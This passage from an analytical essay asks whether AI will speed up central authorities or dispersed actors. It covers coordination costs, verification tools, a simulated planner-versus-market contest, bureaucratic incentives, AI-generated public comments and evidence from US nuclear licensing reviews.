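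Suppose a detour would cost a truck's operator $4 and give each of ten households $1 worth of cleaner air. The detour is worth $6 more than it costs, but nobody will arrange it if the phone calls and paperwork cost $50. If software can do the same work for ten cents, the deal is worth making.

Krier expects agents to form coalitions just as easily. The agents of 10,000 residents could join almost instantly and name a single price for accepting a factory's extra pollution. In the opening case of the AI agent that breaks into servers, the victims' agents could find each other, agree to share their logs, split the cost of an investigator and draft a joint application to a court. The victims would spend less time coordinating, but if all of them had to act, they would still have to wait for the slowest.

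The victims also cannot make a deal with an attacker who does not want one. Krier accepts that a person who intends to release a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with", and he leaves it to the state to prevent such catastrophes and to run the courts that enforce contracts. He opposes merging AI laboratories into a government monopoly, but his bargaining mechanism does not address the strongest argument for one, which concerns these catastrophes. The mechanism would help most with the many agreements that defenders must make with each other.

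Making negotiation easier also does not always make it faster. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity* that people settle partly because their time is scarce. An AI agent's main constraint is computing power, so it can start earlier, hold many negotiations at once and carry on longer. It might start bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. In an emergency, the people using the agents would have to impose a deadline.

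Shahidi and colleagues also describe how AI can cause congestion by making messages easier to send. When job seekers can use AI to customize applications with almost no effort, employers receive too many and find it harder to choose. Incident warnings could cause the same problem if every company's agent sends well-written alerts to every other company. A single attacker could also create many false identities to make an invented threat look widely confirmed. Digital identity systems could help, but actors would need to set them up before the emergency.

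### Coordination among many actors

Klein and Wieczorek's main claim is that AI changes how the work of coordination grows as more actors join. Linking every pair of n organizations directly takes n(n − 1)/2 connections, which is 190 for 20 organizations and 780 for 40. If each organization connects once to a shared protocol instead, they need only n connections. Shared protocols are much older than AI, but earlier ones often broke when one party changed its data format. Klein and Wieczorek argue that language models can translate between formats and repair broken connections.

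The cost of checking the work does not fall in the same way. For a task that involves k organizations, Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of verification as

bk^γ + dqk².

The first term covers checks on each organization separately. Here γ is assumed to be less than 1, because organizations can reuse the same tests. The second term covers checks that the organizations' actions fit together. The variable q, between 0 and 1, measures how often these checks are necessary. The constants b and d set how much each kind of check adds to the total.

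With b and d at 1 and γ at 0.5, going from 4 organizations to 16 doubles the burden of separate checks, from 2 to 4. If q is only 0.1, the total burden rises from 3.6 to 29.6, more than eightfold. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect dispersed arrangements to work well where actors mostly read information or can reverse their actions, and to fail in tightly coupled work such as safety-critical control systems.

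In an AI incident, forty companies can all read the same warning, and one that misreads it does not necessarily harm the rest. But if all forty have to block a dangerous agent at the same moment, each company's action depends on the others', and q is high. AI may therefore speed up a network's warnings much more than its joint actions.

Klein and Wieczorek also argue that liability keeps some costs high however cheap computing becomes. They add the expected cost of mistakes to the cost of running the AI. If wrongly disconnecting a hospital's network would cost $1 million and the tool has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the expected loss is $1,000, compared with perhaps a few cents for the analysis. The hospital's managers will probably want a person to approve the decision, just as a ministry would, so dispersed actors can also have slow approval stages.

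They also predict that AI will favor small specialists in fast-changing fields such as law, medicine and software, and larger firms where knowledge is stable. An outside specialist can spread the cost of keeping up across hundreds of clients, while a large firm has to update all its own systems. The prediction fits the finding that decentralized firms did better in the sectors that the Great Recession hit hardest. It is also a reason to expect a single authority to do worse in a fast takeoff.

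So far, only anecdotes support the model, and Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that they assume γ is below 1 instead of deriving it. They also founded a company that builds the kind of infrastructure they describe. They forecast that a few enormous firms will run the shared protocols, and they warn that one of these firms could become a new central gatekeeper if it came to control identity, reputation or prices.

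### Cheap monitoring and central regulation

Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), applies the idea of transaction costs to regulators. Central regulation exists partly to save effort. To use invented numbers, if it costs $20 to check whether a taxi driver is safe, 1,000 passengers would spend $20,000 checking for themselves, while a licensing commission could check once for everybody. If AI reduces the cost of a check to a cent, all 1,000 passengers can do it for $10 in total, and the commission loses much of its advantage.

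Hammond's real-world example is ride-sharing. Cities used to license taxis through public commissions. Apps then matched riders directly with drivers and used ratings and monitoring to control quality. By his figures, taxis' share of trips in New York City fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. He expects the same to happen elsewhere, with private platforms and AI-assisted insurers vouching for food, workplaces and products. He also expects AI-written lawsuits to overwhelm the courts, and AI arbitrators to settle such disputes in an afternoon.

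The ride-sharing example is less favorable to dispersed actors than it looks, because a ride-sharing company is a central authority for its own drivers. It applies one set of rules to them and sees every trip. Passengers gained a choice between platforms but did not start checking drivers themselves. The commission could also monitor drivers cheaply, so Hammond's conclusion depends on governments adopting AI more slowly than companies do. He states this assumption for the United States and imagines other countries reforming faster.

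Hammond does not welcome the result either. In his scenario, private cities and companies protect their own residents and customers, while the federal government can no longer protect everyone else. The story ends around 2045, when engineers in one such city are ready to switch on a superintelligence and nobody is left to stop them. The private institutions respond quickly to burglars, unsafe cars and computer viruses, which harm their own customers, but none of them is responsible for a danger to the whole country.

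### Tools for noticing, negotiating and verifying

Forethought, a research organization, has tried to specify tools for dispersed actors. Its *Design sketches* (2026) covers strategic awareness, meaning an understanding of what is happening and what might happen next, and its *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* covers negotiation, oversight and verification. The table matches the main proposals with the stages of a response and gives Forethought's view of how much of each already exists.

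| Tool | Stage it would shorten | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated analysis of public information | Detection, analysis | In part; the full system is a design |
| Forecasting | Analysis | Yes, at about the level of strong human forecasters |
| Scenario planning | Analysis | A basic version is feasible, but hard to validate |
| Oversight of institutions' records | Detection | The analysis works; continuous access to records is a design |
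| Automated negotiation | Drafting, coordination | Possible for low stakes; a design for high stakes |
| AI arbitration | Review and approval | Basic steps work; a trusted neutral judge is a design |
| Confidential verification | Reporting, checks on implementation | Mostly a design |

The tool for analysing public information would let someone click on a news story and get a short report on the likely motives of the people involved. A journalist who read that a company had suddenly withdrawn a model could see the company's recent filings, its earlier statements and several possible explanations. Forethought thinks current models can already propose plausible explanations, but knowing which one is right is much harder. The most important facts are often private, and companies may reveal even less once they know everybody has such a tool.

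Oversight tools would help where an institution's own files contain evidence of a problem. An AI system would compare internal records with public claims and report inconsistencies to an outside body, without showing anyone the full records. Forethought's example is the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Oversight bodies could use such tools now on records they can already see. Continuous access would often require new laws, and the institutions might resist.

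In automated negotiation, each party's AI delegate gives confidential information to a neutral mediator, which looks for a deal that all parties would accept. For example, five companies that need to block the same AI agent could each tell the mediator privately how much revenue they would lose, and the mediator could propose how to share the losses. But a company might exaggerate its losses to get a better deal. Forethought notes that, according to impossibility theorems, no mediator can always remove this incentive without giving up many good deals. It adds that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations is not possible today.

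Confidential verification would let a company prove that it has kept an agreement without showing its rivals the evidence. The two sides would choose an AI auditor and agree on questions, such as whether the company has suspended a model. The auditor would examine the company's data, give both sides the same answers and an account of how good its access was, and then delete the data. An agreement that nobody would otherwise trust could then take effect during a crisis.

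The difficulty is trusting the auditor. Ambitious versions would use special hardware or cryptography to prove that the auditor ran the agreed program and leaked nothing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) includes confidential computing among the approaches it considers workable for international agreements. ARIA, however, describes cryptography for computing on private data as improving quickly but "not practical yet for many applications". Rival states would also need to agree on the hardware and the questions beforehand, which could take far longer than the crisis itself.

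Even if the tools work, dispersed actors may not get them first. Because the strategic-awareness tools may need a lot of time and computing power, Forethought expects governments, companies and other organizations to be the main users, and most of the public to benefit indirectly. A government could use the same forecasts and analysis of public information to strengthen its own central agencies.

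Forethought also worries that tools for cooperation could be used for collusion. Confidential negotiation could help companies fix prices, criminals organize or a small group plan a coup, and AI companies might coordinate against the rest of society. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that tools for making binding commitments could encourage extortion by making threats more credible. Small groups with a clear shared interest already find it easier to organize than the public does. Forethought still expects some versions of the technology to do more good than harm, but treats this as an open question. If watchdogs can secretly coordinate with the companies they watch, a network may respond more slowly than it would without these tools.

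### A simulated contest between a planner and markets

The central planner did better in the most direct formal comparison so far. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* simulates economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. It scores each system by its *loss*, a weighted sum of eleven failings such as unmet need, inequality, corruption and rights violations.

The planner observes demand with an error of about 3% in a representative run. It then calculates how much every sector must produce, including what the sectors need from each other. If d is the list of final demands and A records how much of each product the other sectors use, total output x must satisfy x = Ax + d, which gives x = (I − A)⁻¹d. In the ordinary market, firms respond to prices that rise and fall over ten rounds. An improved market has smoother prices and more backup supply.

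| Simulated economies | Planner's loss | Ordinary market's loss | Improved market's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training cases | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| 5 test cases | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 further cases | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner beat both markets in every case. A search for conditions in which it would lose to the improved market found none, though the search took only 18 steps for each type of economy. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8% of essential demand unmet, compared with 78% in the ordinary market and 67% in the improved one.

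The paper argues that these results do not show that planning is better, because the simulation favors the planner in several ways. It assigns firms to sectors at random and never lets them enter a new one. With 140 firms and 150 sectors, about 59 sectors should have no firm (150 × (149/150)¹⁴⁰), and the case checked in the paper had 61. The planner also knows the true table A, while the firms neither see it nor have to buy their inputs. The program sets the planner's rights violations to zero whatever happens. Running 100 more cases could not correct any of this, since every case has the same rules.

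The fuel crisis is equally hard to interpret because, in the program, the planner puts essential sectors first and the market has no comparable rule. Real dispersed systems can have strategic reserves, mutual aid or emergency purchasing. A market with one of these might have left much less demand unmet.

The simulation's biggest omission on response time is any delay for the planner. The markets need ten rounds to adjust, while the planner's supply follows from a single calculation. "Bureaucratic delay" is one of the ten kinds of stress in the simulation, but it does not appear in the equations for the planner's supply. A fairer test would make the planner wait for reports and approvals, and would let firms enter the empty sectors after spending a realistic amount of time and money.

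## The view that rules and incentives, not information, set the pace

The simulated planner and markets in the last comparison shared a single score, so nobody had to argue about whether unmet need mattered more than corruption, as real officials constantly do. On the third view, these arguments, the rules for settling them and the rewards for the people involved determine how fast governments move. Faster reading and drafting would then change little for either a ministry or a network of courts, firms and auditors.

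### What bureaucracies do

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi defend a version of this view in *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026). They object to the idea that a bureaucracy is a device for carrying out a leader's orders. People who hold that idea think the main problem is that orders get distorted at each layer of staff. Advanced AI then looks like the solution, because it could replace the staff with agents that do exactly what the leader wants.

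Herbert Simon's work on limited minds supports the case for central authorities, but Farrell and Shalizi draw a different lesson from his writing on public administration. Simon and two co-authors described the Work Projects Administration, a US jobs agency of the 1930s, which had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. The War Production Board had to weigh the needs of the war against those of civilians. Officials had no common unit for comparing such aims, so at every level they kept compromising and revising their goals.

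Suppose an agency can suspend an AI system that has been breaking into servers, but hospitals also rely on that system. Suspending it would prevent 100 break-ins and delay 20 operations. If a delayed operation is as bad as four break-ins, the delays are equivalent to 80 break-ins and the agency should suspend the system. If it is as bad as six, they are equivalent to 120 and the agency should not. AI can improve the estimates of 100 and 20, but better estimates do not settle whether the right weight is four or six.

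Farrell and Shalizi adopt the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea that most coordination is mutual adjustment, in which officials change their plans in response to each other without an order from above. For example, a cyber agency might postpone a shutdown by a day because the health department needs time to move hospitals to another system. Central orders may account for only a small part of a government's coordination, so a tool that transmits them perfectly would improve only that part.

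Their other main concept is *coarse graining*, which means discarding detail to make a situation manageable. Grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. This made trade much faster, but it also let grain elevator owners mix good wheat with worse until the blend barely qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how a technical scheme worked against them.

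A language model's summary of 10,000 reports is also a coarse graining, a simplified picture that loses detail. Farrell and Shalizi, like Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, note that AI does worse on rare cases, and they add that it may give no sign that a case is unusual. Human officials can use a strange case to rethink what a policy means, but an automated system may apply the old categories with too much confidence.

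Farrell and Shalizi still expect AI to be very useful. It could connect paperwork in a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida and Washington, which would ease Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge. It could also translate between the branches of the US military, whose terms differ so much that the Pentagon has a program to standardize them. But some differences in wording reflect real differences in how the branches operate, and a smooth translation could hide those real differences until an operation goes wrong. The branches would still compete for money. A Navy officer who thinks an Air Force project is wasteful has good reason to tell friends in Congress, however well the two services' computers communicate.

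They conclude that AI may fully automate some official processes but will not produce a bureaucracy without people. Their argument about rare cases supports this less strongly, because it depends on how good the models are and because human officials also handle unfamiliar cases badly. Their argument about conflicting aims would hold even for a much more capable system. But it bears more on legitimacy than on speed, since a leader can choose a weight of six in a minute and have AI apply it everywhere, even if the choice is unfair or foolish.

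### Expectations of AI and the Department of Government Efficiency

Farrell and Shalizi think the mistaken picture of bureaucracy has already had consequences. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), led by Elon Musk, made deep cuts to US federal agencies in 2025 and tried to use language models for many kinds of government work, often very badly. In this picture, civil servants exist only to carry out the president's program, so dismissing them seems to do little harm if AI will soon do that better. Shortly after the 2024 election, one of them asked a person close to DOGE whether firing many experts would harm national security. The person replied that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, would arrive in 2026, and that most of the jobs would have to go then anyway.

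One anonymous conversation is weak evidence of a whole project's motives, and Farrell and Shalizi describe these expectations as only one of many overlapping causes. Farrell adds in Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* that ideas about AI probably did not motivate everyone who wanted to shrink the government.

In the same post, Farrell separates DOGE from reformers who also want a faster government. DOGE's supporters thought officials should respond mainly to the people at the top. The reformers want to trust officials more, so that they can respond to the public and work with colleagues in other departments with less red tape. Both programs could shorten response times. Inspectors can act sooner if they no longer need approval, which makes their agency more like a network, or if their director approves everything at once with an AI system's help, which makes it more centralized.

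### Capacity and incentives

Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, is more hopeful about what AI could do for agencies. In "AGI's Bureaucratic Future", an essay in the magazine *Pax Machina*, he defines bureaucracy as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale". AI could improve all four. A food regulator, for instance, might spot contamination earlier, compare more explanations, choose between recalls faster and find out what worked ten years ago. Caputo also thinks AI could make an agency's reasoning easier for outsiders to follow.

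The economist James Broughel (2026) replied in the same magazine with *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*. He agrees with Caputo that personal AI agents could not fulfil Krier's hope of replacing shared rules with private bargains. But he thinks Caputo describes what agencies can produce and leaves out what their officials want. Broughel argues that the formal process the public sees is largely for show and that most decisions take shape elsewhere. An agency could then use AI to write more convincing justifications for decisions it would have made anyway.

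Incentives can also cancel a gain in speed. Suppose an official will take the blame for a mistaken shutdown but not for waiting. Before AI, this official might have waited three weeks for one more report. With AI, the report arrives in an hour, but the official can then ask for another, and still decides only when waiting has become more dangerous than acting.

In a rejoinder, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives but argues that AGI might help create them. Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agency decisions directly, which he calls "the other half of scrutability". He concedes that legal reforms are probably necessary and that more capable government might not be more accountable.

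This reply is plausible where the evidence is public. A court's AI system could compare a new rule with the agency's full file and find an objection the agency never answered. Such a system helps less when an agency conceals how it reached its decision. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026), the legal scholar Bridget Dooling notes that US agencies already use AI to write regulations but do not say which ones. Because AI-written text can pass undetected, people who want to challenge an improper use of AI may not know which rules to challenge. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) also raises the concern that AI will make decisions harder to explain and defend.

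If outside checks do work, they may slow agencies down. Former federal officials warn in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) that courts may overturn actions that involved AI. In the bottleneck example, the invented agency saved 36 days by making analysis and drafting ten times faster. If using AI also raised the chance of a reversal in court by 15 percentage points, and each reversal added 300 days, the average delay would be 45 days, more than the agency had saved. Checking the AI's work more carefully could prevent this, but that also takes time.

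### When expert-sounding comments cost nothing

Broughel's most original argument concerns the information that agencies receive from outside. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency that proposes a regulation generally has to accept public comments and must consider them. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 52 program offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in final rules.

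A detailed comment used to require expertise and perhaps a lawyer's time. The expense favored large companies, some of which overwhelmed agencies with technical material that nobody else could afford to answer. But it also helped officials judge comments, because a person who had paid for a careful one probably had a stake in the outcome and something to say. Once AI can write an expert-sounding comment for almost nothing, officials can no longer infer either from a comment's polish.

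Broughel compares the result to the economist George Akerlof's market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth $10,000 and half $2,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will pay no more than the average, $6,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only the bad cars remain, and buyers offer even less. The good cars go unsold even though some people would gladly pay their full value.

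Suppose an agency receives 100 polished comments, 80 of them from people with useful knowledge. An official who reads one an hour finds a useful comment about every 75 minutes. If AI adds 9,900 polished but empty comments, the official needs 125 hours to find one. The agency decides to read only 500 of the 10,000 carefully. Suppose a company would have to spend $5,000 on tests for its comment and would gain $50,000 if officials took it seriously. With a 5% chance of a careful reading, the comment is worth $2,500 to the company on average, which is less than the tests cost. The company doesn't write it, and the share of useful comments falls further.

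Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that if most people use AI to write their comments, good structure and style stop indicating effort or knowledge, even when every comment is genuine. They call the resulting overload "congested bureaucracy". Checking that every commenter is a real person would not solve this.

The best-known flood of fake comments came in 2017, before generative AI, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the repeal were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported. A group representing broadband companies paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 49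 cents each, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The contractors were supposed to attract real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but instead they made up comments and attached real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old college student submitted another 7.7 million using automated software and invented identities, The Daily Beast reported.

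The security expert Bruce Schneier (2021) argued that investigators caught this fraud because it was relatively crude, and that AI would make fakes look genuine. He worried that they would drown out real citizens. Even the crude version took a long time to expose, and the attorney general's report came out in May 2021, more than three years after the repeal. The commission still reached a decision in 2017 despite the fake comments, so the case is better evidence that they can corrupt a process than that they delay it.

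Comments on other federal rules have also multiplied. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted those published on regulations.gov, which most major agencies use but the FCC does not. The average rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025. It rose because a few controversial proposals attracted enormous organized responses and such proposals became more common, not because agencies proposed more rules. Much of this growth predates generative AI, so the totals do not show that AI caused it.

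The law does not require agencies to count comments as votes, and Marcum and Paine stress that the substance of distinct arguments is what matters legally. Counts would also be a poor guide, because until September 2026 anyone could inflate the count displayed on regulations.gov by claiming to represent up to 999,999 people. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a test in which they raised one proposal's count from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposal about research grants when the real figure was a little over 164,000. The government removed the loophole within about two months of Marcum and Haddad's first report, though they do not know whether the report was the reason.

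The lemons argument is weaker when an agency can verify the claims in a comment. A used-car buyer cannot easily test the engine, but an official can check a laboratory result or a company's shipping records, and AI makes such checks easier. AI can also group thousands of near-identical comments so that officials read the argument once. The difficulty remains for claims that are hard to verify, such as a small manufacturer's forecast that a rule would force it to close, and for unusual comments that fit no group. Farrell and Shalizi cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argues that AI is good at finding common themes in comments but poor at recognizing a new and specific problem, which is often what an agency most needs to hear about.

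The problem extends to emergencies. If convincing AI-generated false reports filled the Australian agency's tip-off inbox, staff would have less reason to believe a real one, and outside researchers would have less reason to send one.

### An overpowering state and an outpaced one

Broughel expects government to do more, but not to do it better. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider what happens if a government's power changes greatly. They define AGI as a system at least as good as 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They borrow the "narrow corridor" idea from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that free societies survive only while the state and society keep each other in check.

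AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. A state that uses it for surveillance and for decisions that officials used to make could become what they call a "despotic Leviathan". If companies, criminals and private groups adopt AGI faster, people may stop relying on the state, which becomes an "absent Leviathan" unable to govern them. Bullock argues in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that a government lets bad actors outrun it if it adopts AI too slowly, and risks AI surveillance if it adopts AI too fast, without safeguards. The three recommend human oversight, technology that protects privacy and rules that adapt as AI changes.

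In his 2023 series for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond predicted that widespread access to powerful AI would destabilize institutions at least as much as the printing press did. Printing contributed to civil wars but eventually helped consolidate the modern nation-state. If AI follows the same course, dispersed actors might gain first and central authorities later.

Farrell and Shalizi criticize Bullock and colleagues for imagining that one vast AGI system could carry out all of a bureaucracy's tasks through a single interface. That passage seems to treat government as a problem of processing capacity. But Bullock and colleagues also give one of the clearest examples of information failing to speed up a decision. They cite a field evaluation of a tax department that used an AI model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms the model flagged did not exist,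 but the department was slow and inconsistent in acting on the warnings because it had no clear procedure for following them up.

A competent manager could probably have fixed the tax department's problem, which was neither a protection for taxpayers nor a political dispute. The US judiciary's trouble writing its own rules about AI is harder to fix. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials have vivid examples of the risks but are close to shelving the project. Lawyers and judges disagree about how much work the rules would create for litigators and how to define AI. More examples would not settle a dispute over who should bear the burden. Courts are part of the pluralist network, so the same obstacle can slow dispersed actors too.

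### Delays that a leader can abolish

If rules cause most of the delay, the third view has a serious weakness, because people can change rules. A leader who abolished the invented agency's 60-day approval stage would cut its response time from 150 days to 90 without any AI, while using AI only to speed up analysis and drafting would cut it to 114. Doing both would cut it to 54. If the deadline is 60 days, the agency needs both changes to meet it, so a leader who has the tools gains a new reason to abolish the approvals.

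But approvals also catch mistakes. Suppose half of the orders issued without review target the wrong system, and the agency has to start again each time. The average time to an effective order is 108 days, only slightly less than the 114 days with review, assuming reviewed orders are always right. If only a tenth of the unreviewed orders are wrong, the average is 60 days. The time a leader saves by abolishing review therefore depends on how often the review would have changed the decision.

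How much time a leader can save by removing a procedure also depends on why the delay existed. If a company has a week to contest a shutdown order, a leader can abolish that right and save the week, but the company loses its chance to object. If the delay comes from a dispute between the health department and the cyber agency about whether to shut down a hospital system, the two will still disagree after the leader cancels their meeting. The health department may then carry out the order slowly or quietly exempt some hospitals, which would move part of the delay from approval to implementation.

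Leaders can remove checks in democracies as well as dictatorships. Schneier and Sanders (2025) write in *AI in Government* that under DOGE, officials avoided or ignored transparency and privacy requirements, the administration fired agencies' independent inspectors general, and Congress's instructions on spending were disrupted. For months it was unclear who was in charge. Legal protections slow a government down only while courts, legislators or officials are able and willing to enforce them. The argument that AI cannot speed up central authorities because the law requires consultation therefore applies mainly to countries where that enforcement works.

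Incentives are a problem under any form of government. Dictators depend on police, analysts and administrators who may shirk, steal or conspire, and the most capable subordinates are the best placed to stage a coup. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) explains that dictators have therefore usually chosen loyal people over talented ones, which has left their states bad at handling crises. He and Schneier argue that AI could help dictators escape this problem by watching subordinates more closely, for instance by flagging a change in a local official's spending without relying on informants, or by replacing them.

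If either method works, AI might speed up a dictatorship more than a democracy whose delays come mostly from courts and consultation. A dictator could already ignore those, and the regime's delays came from the fear and incompetence of its own officials. The third view would then be wrong about the most centralized governments. Independent firms and foreign states are harder to speed up this way, because no common superior can order them to stop disagreeing or replace the people who do.

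## Whether faster analysis and drafting shorten official decisions

If rules and incentives cause most official delay, agencies that adopt AI should produce more analysis and drafts without deciding much sooner. The best evidence against this comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. Its chief data officer, Basia Sall, said in June 2026 that AI was shortening the agency's reviews. Graham (2026) puts the reduction at months in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*.

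The NRC is a good test case. It is a central authority whose staff report to a small commission, which makes the final decision. The staff review applications largely by comparing long technical documents with rules and precedents, which language models do well. The share of the work that AI can speed up, p in the bottleneck formula, should therefore be larger than in most agencies.

### Nuclear licensing

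NRC staff have finished several recent safety reviews early. The table uses the planned and actual times from the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, a web page last updated in December 2025.

| Review | Planned months | Actual months | Time saved | Resources saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1 | 21 | 18 | 14% | 6% |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | 14 | 10 | 29% | 43% |
| Abilene Christian University reactor | 22 | 21 | 5% | 13% |
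| Columbia-class submarine propulsion | 14 | 10 | 29% | 29% |
| NuScale US460 design | 24 | 22 | 8% | 8% |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 | 27 | 18 | 33% | 11% |

The plans are the NRC's own forecasts, so a cautious forecast could make an ordinary review look quick. Still, nine months is a large saving for Kemmerer, the first commercial non-water-cooled reactor to reach this stage in over 50 years.

It is hard to give AI much of the credit because the NRC adopted generative AI so late. Its first such tool, a chatbot called SimplifAI that answers staff questions from the agency's own documents, launched in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Both Hermes reviews had ended by then, and more than 14 of Kemmerer's 18 months had passed. In March 2026 Sall said that most of the agency's AI uses were still pilots and that it was taking "small steps"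 because adopting AI too fast could set it back.

Kemmerer's review took 33% less time but used only 11% fewer resources, which also suggests another cause for the speedup. If AI had done much of the analysis, the staff should have needed much less labor. They apparently did most of the work they had expected to do, in fewer months.

The environmental review of the same plant took 8,000 hours of work instead of the expected 15,000, and 17 months instead of 24. The NRC's *Report to Congress and the Office of Management and Budget* attributes the savings to running reviews at the same time, posting milestones on a public dashboard, talking to the company before it applied, and replacing some formal requests for information with simpler requests for confirmation. The report does not list AI among the reasons, and the staff had published their draft two months before SimplifAI existed.

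An executive order in May 2025 also directed the commission to set limits of no more than 12 or 18 months for its licensing decisions, according to the NRC's account of its reforms. The NRC finished Kemmerer's review in 18 months instead of the planned 27. Staff had less to do in some cases. Hermes 2 reused environmental information from Hermes 1, and an expert committee that advises the commission now looks only at new or notable issues. The NRC (2026) reported that staff had considerably shortened their environmental documents by March 2026. An opening statement at the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to Examine NRC's Proposed FY 2027 Budget* (2026) predicted that licensing would need less time and fewer staff because of "the efficiencies that were directed".

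AI could more plausibly have sped up a later review, of the Tennessee Valley Authority's application to build a reactor at Clinch River. The NRC accepted the application in July 2025, a month before SimplifAI launched. Staff finished the final safety evaluation on 25 June 2026, in less than 12 months instead of the planned 17, according to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. AI could have helped for almost all of that time, but the new deadlines, the lessons from Kemmerer and an environmental study that only had to supplement an earlier one could also have shortened the review.

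Clinch River also illustrates the difference between finishing a task and making a decision. At the end of June the Authority still had no permit, because the law required a hearing and the commission had not yet voted. Staff saved five months, but the permit will come five months sooner only if the hearing and the vote do too.

When the owner of a working reactor asks the NRC for permission to raise its power output, 17 technical branches may have to examine about 120 technical areas. Nakanishi's slides, *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, describe how the NRC uses AI in these reviews. The tool summarizes the plant for the first meeting, checks that the application is complete, finds precedents, compares the application with questions that staff asked in earlier cases, and proposes which sections deserve the closest scrutiny. That last use could save the most time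 because staff can skim the sections ranked low, but they could miss a problem if the ranking is wrong.

The NRC could run a proper test in these reviews by giving the tool to reviewers for a random half of the technical areas and comparing how long each half took, how many questions the reviewers asked and how many mistakes a second team found. As of November 2026, the accomplishments listed on the NRC's AI page, *Super Intelligence* (2026), were a steering committee, a workshop and a strategic plan. Sall's claim may be right about particular reviews, but it is still an official's claim, and the page gives no figure for time saved.

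The timing figures also don't show whether the faster reviews are as careful as the slower ones. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59 (FedScoop, *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*, 2026). Many of those who left were senior experts. An agency that works faster after such losses may have become more efficient or may be checking less. A missed flaw in a reactor design might not be found for years.

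### Faster applications

AI has produced a much larger measured time saving in applicants' work. In a test for the US Department of Energy, a tool called Gordian drafted a 208-page chapter of a license application in about a day. A team would normally need four to six weeks, according to ANS's *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing*. Counting five working days a week, that is 20 to 30 times faster.

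The result was a first draft that still needed expert review. Gordian flagged missing and inconsistent information in its source documents, which could prevent later rounds of questions. But it sometimes confused a safety limit, which a reactor must never exceed, with the reactor's normal operating range, so an engineer has to check every such number. The four to six weeks also do not include the regulator's review.

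Even if the draft were perfect, saving a month would make little difference to an 18-month review. Faster drafting could also add to the NRC's work, because companies that can prepare applications cheaply may submit more of them. The agency already expects more licensing work.

Dave (2026) forecasts much larger savings in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, estimating that a redesigned, AI-supported review process could save 65% of the time and up to 77% of the labor. He also estimates that applying the idea to all US regulatory paperwork, which he says costs $426.5 billion a year, would save almost 1% of the country's economic output. That is about 77% of the whole bill, so the estimate seems to assume that all regulatory paperwork could be reduced as much as reactor applications. Dave's figures appear to be estimates of what the process could do, and he adds that adopting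 it would take political will.

### Writing and changing regulations

Some of the NRC's faster licensing depends on new regulations, which take time to make. One lets applicants use data from reactors that the Energy and War Departments have already tested. The dates below come from the NRC's status report and *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
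| Public comment | 2 April to 4 May | 32 |
| Reading comments, revision and approval | 4 May to 22 October | 171 |
| Publication | The following week | About 7 |
| Waiting period before the rule takes effect | After publication | 30 |
| **Total** | | **About 240** |

The NRC received 136 separate submissions. If each took an hour to read, one person could have read them all in 17 working days, and a small team in less than a week. A tool that read them instantly would have made little difference to the 240 days. AI could have saved more time on the revisions, but the NRC has not published how it divided the 171 days between writing and approval.

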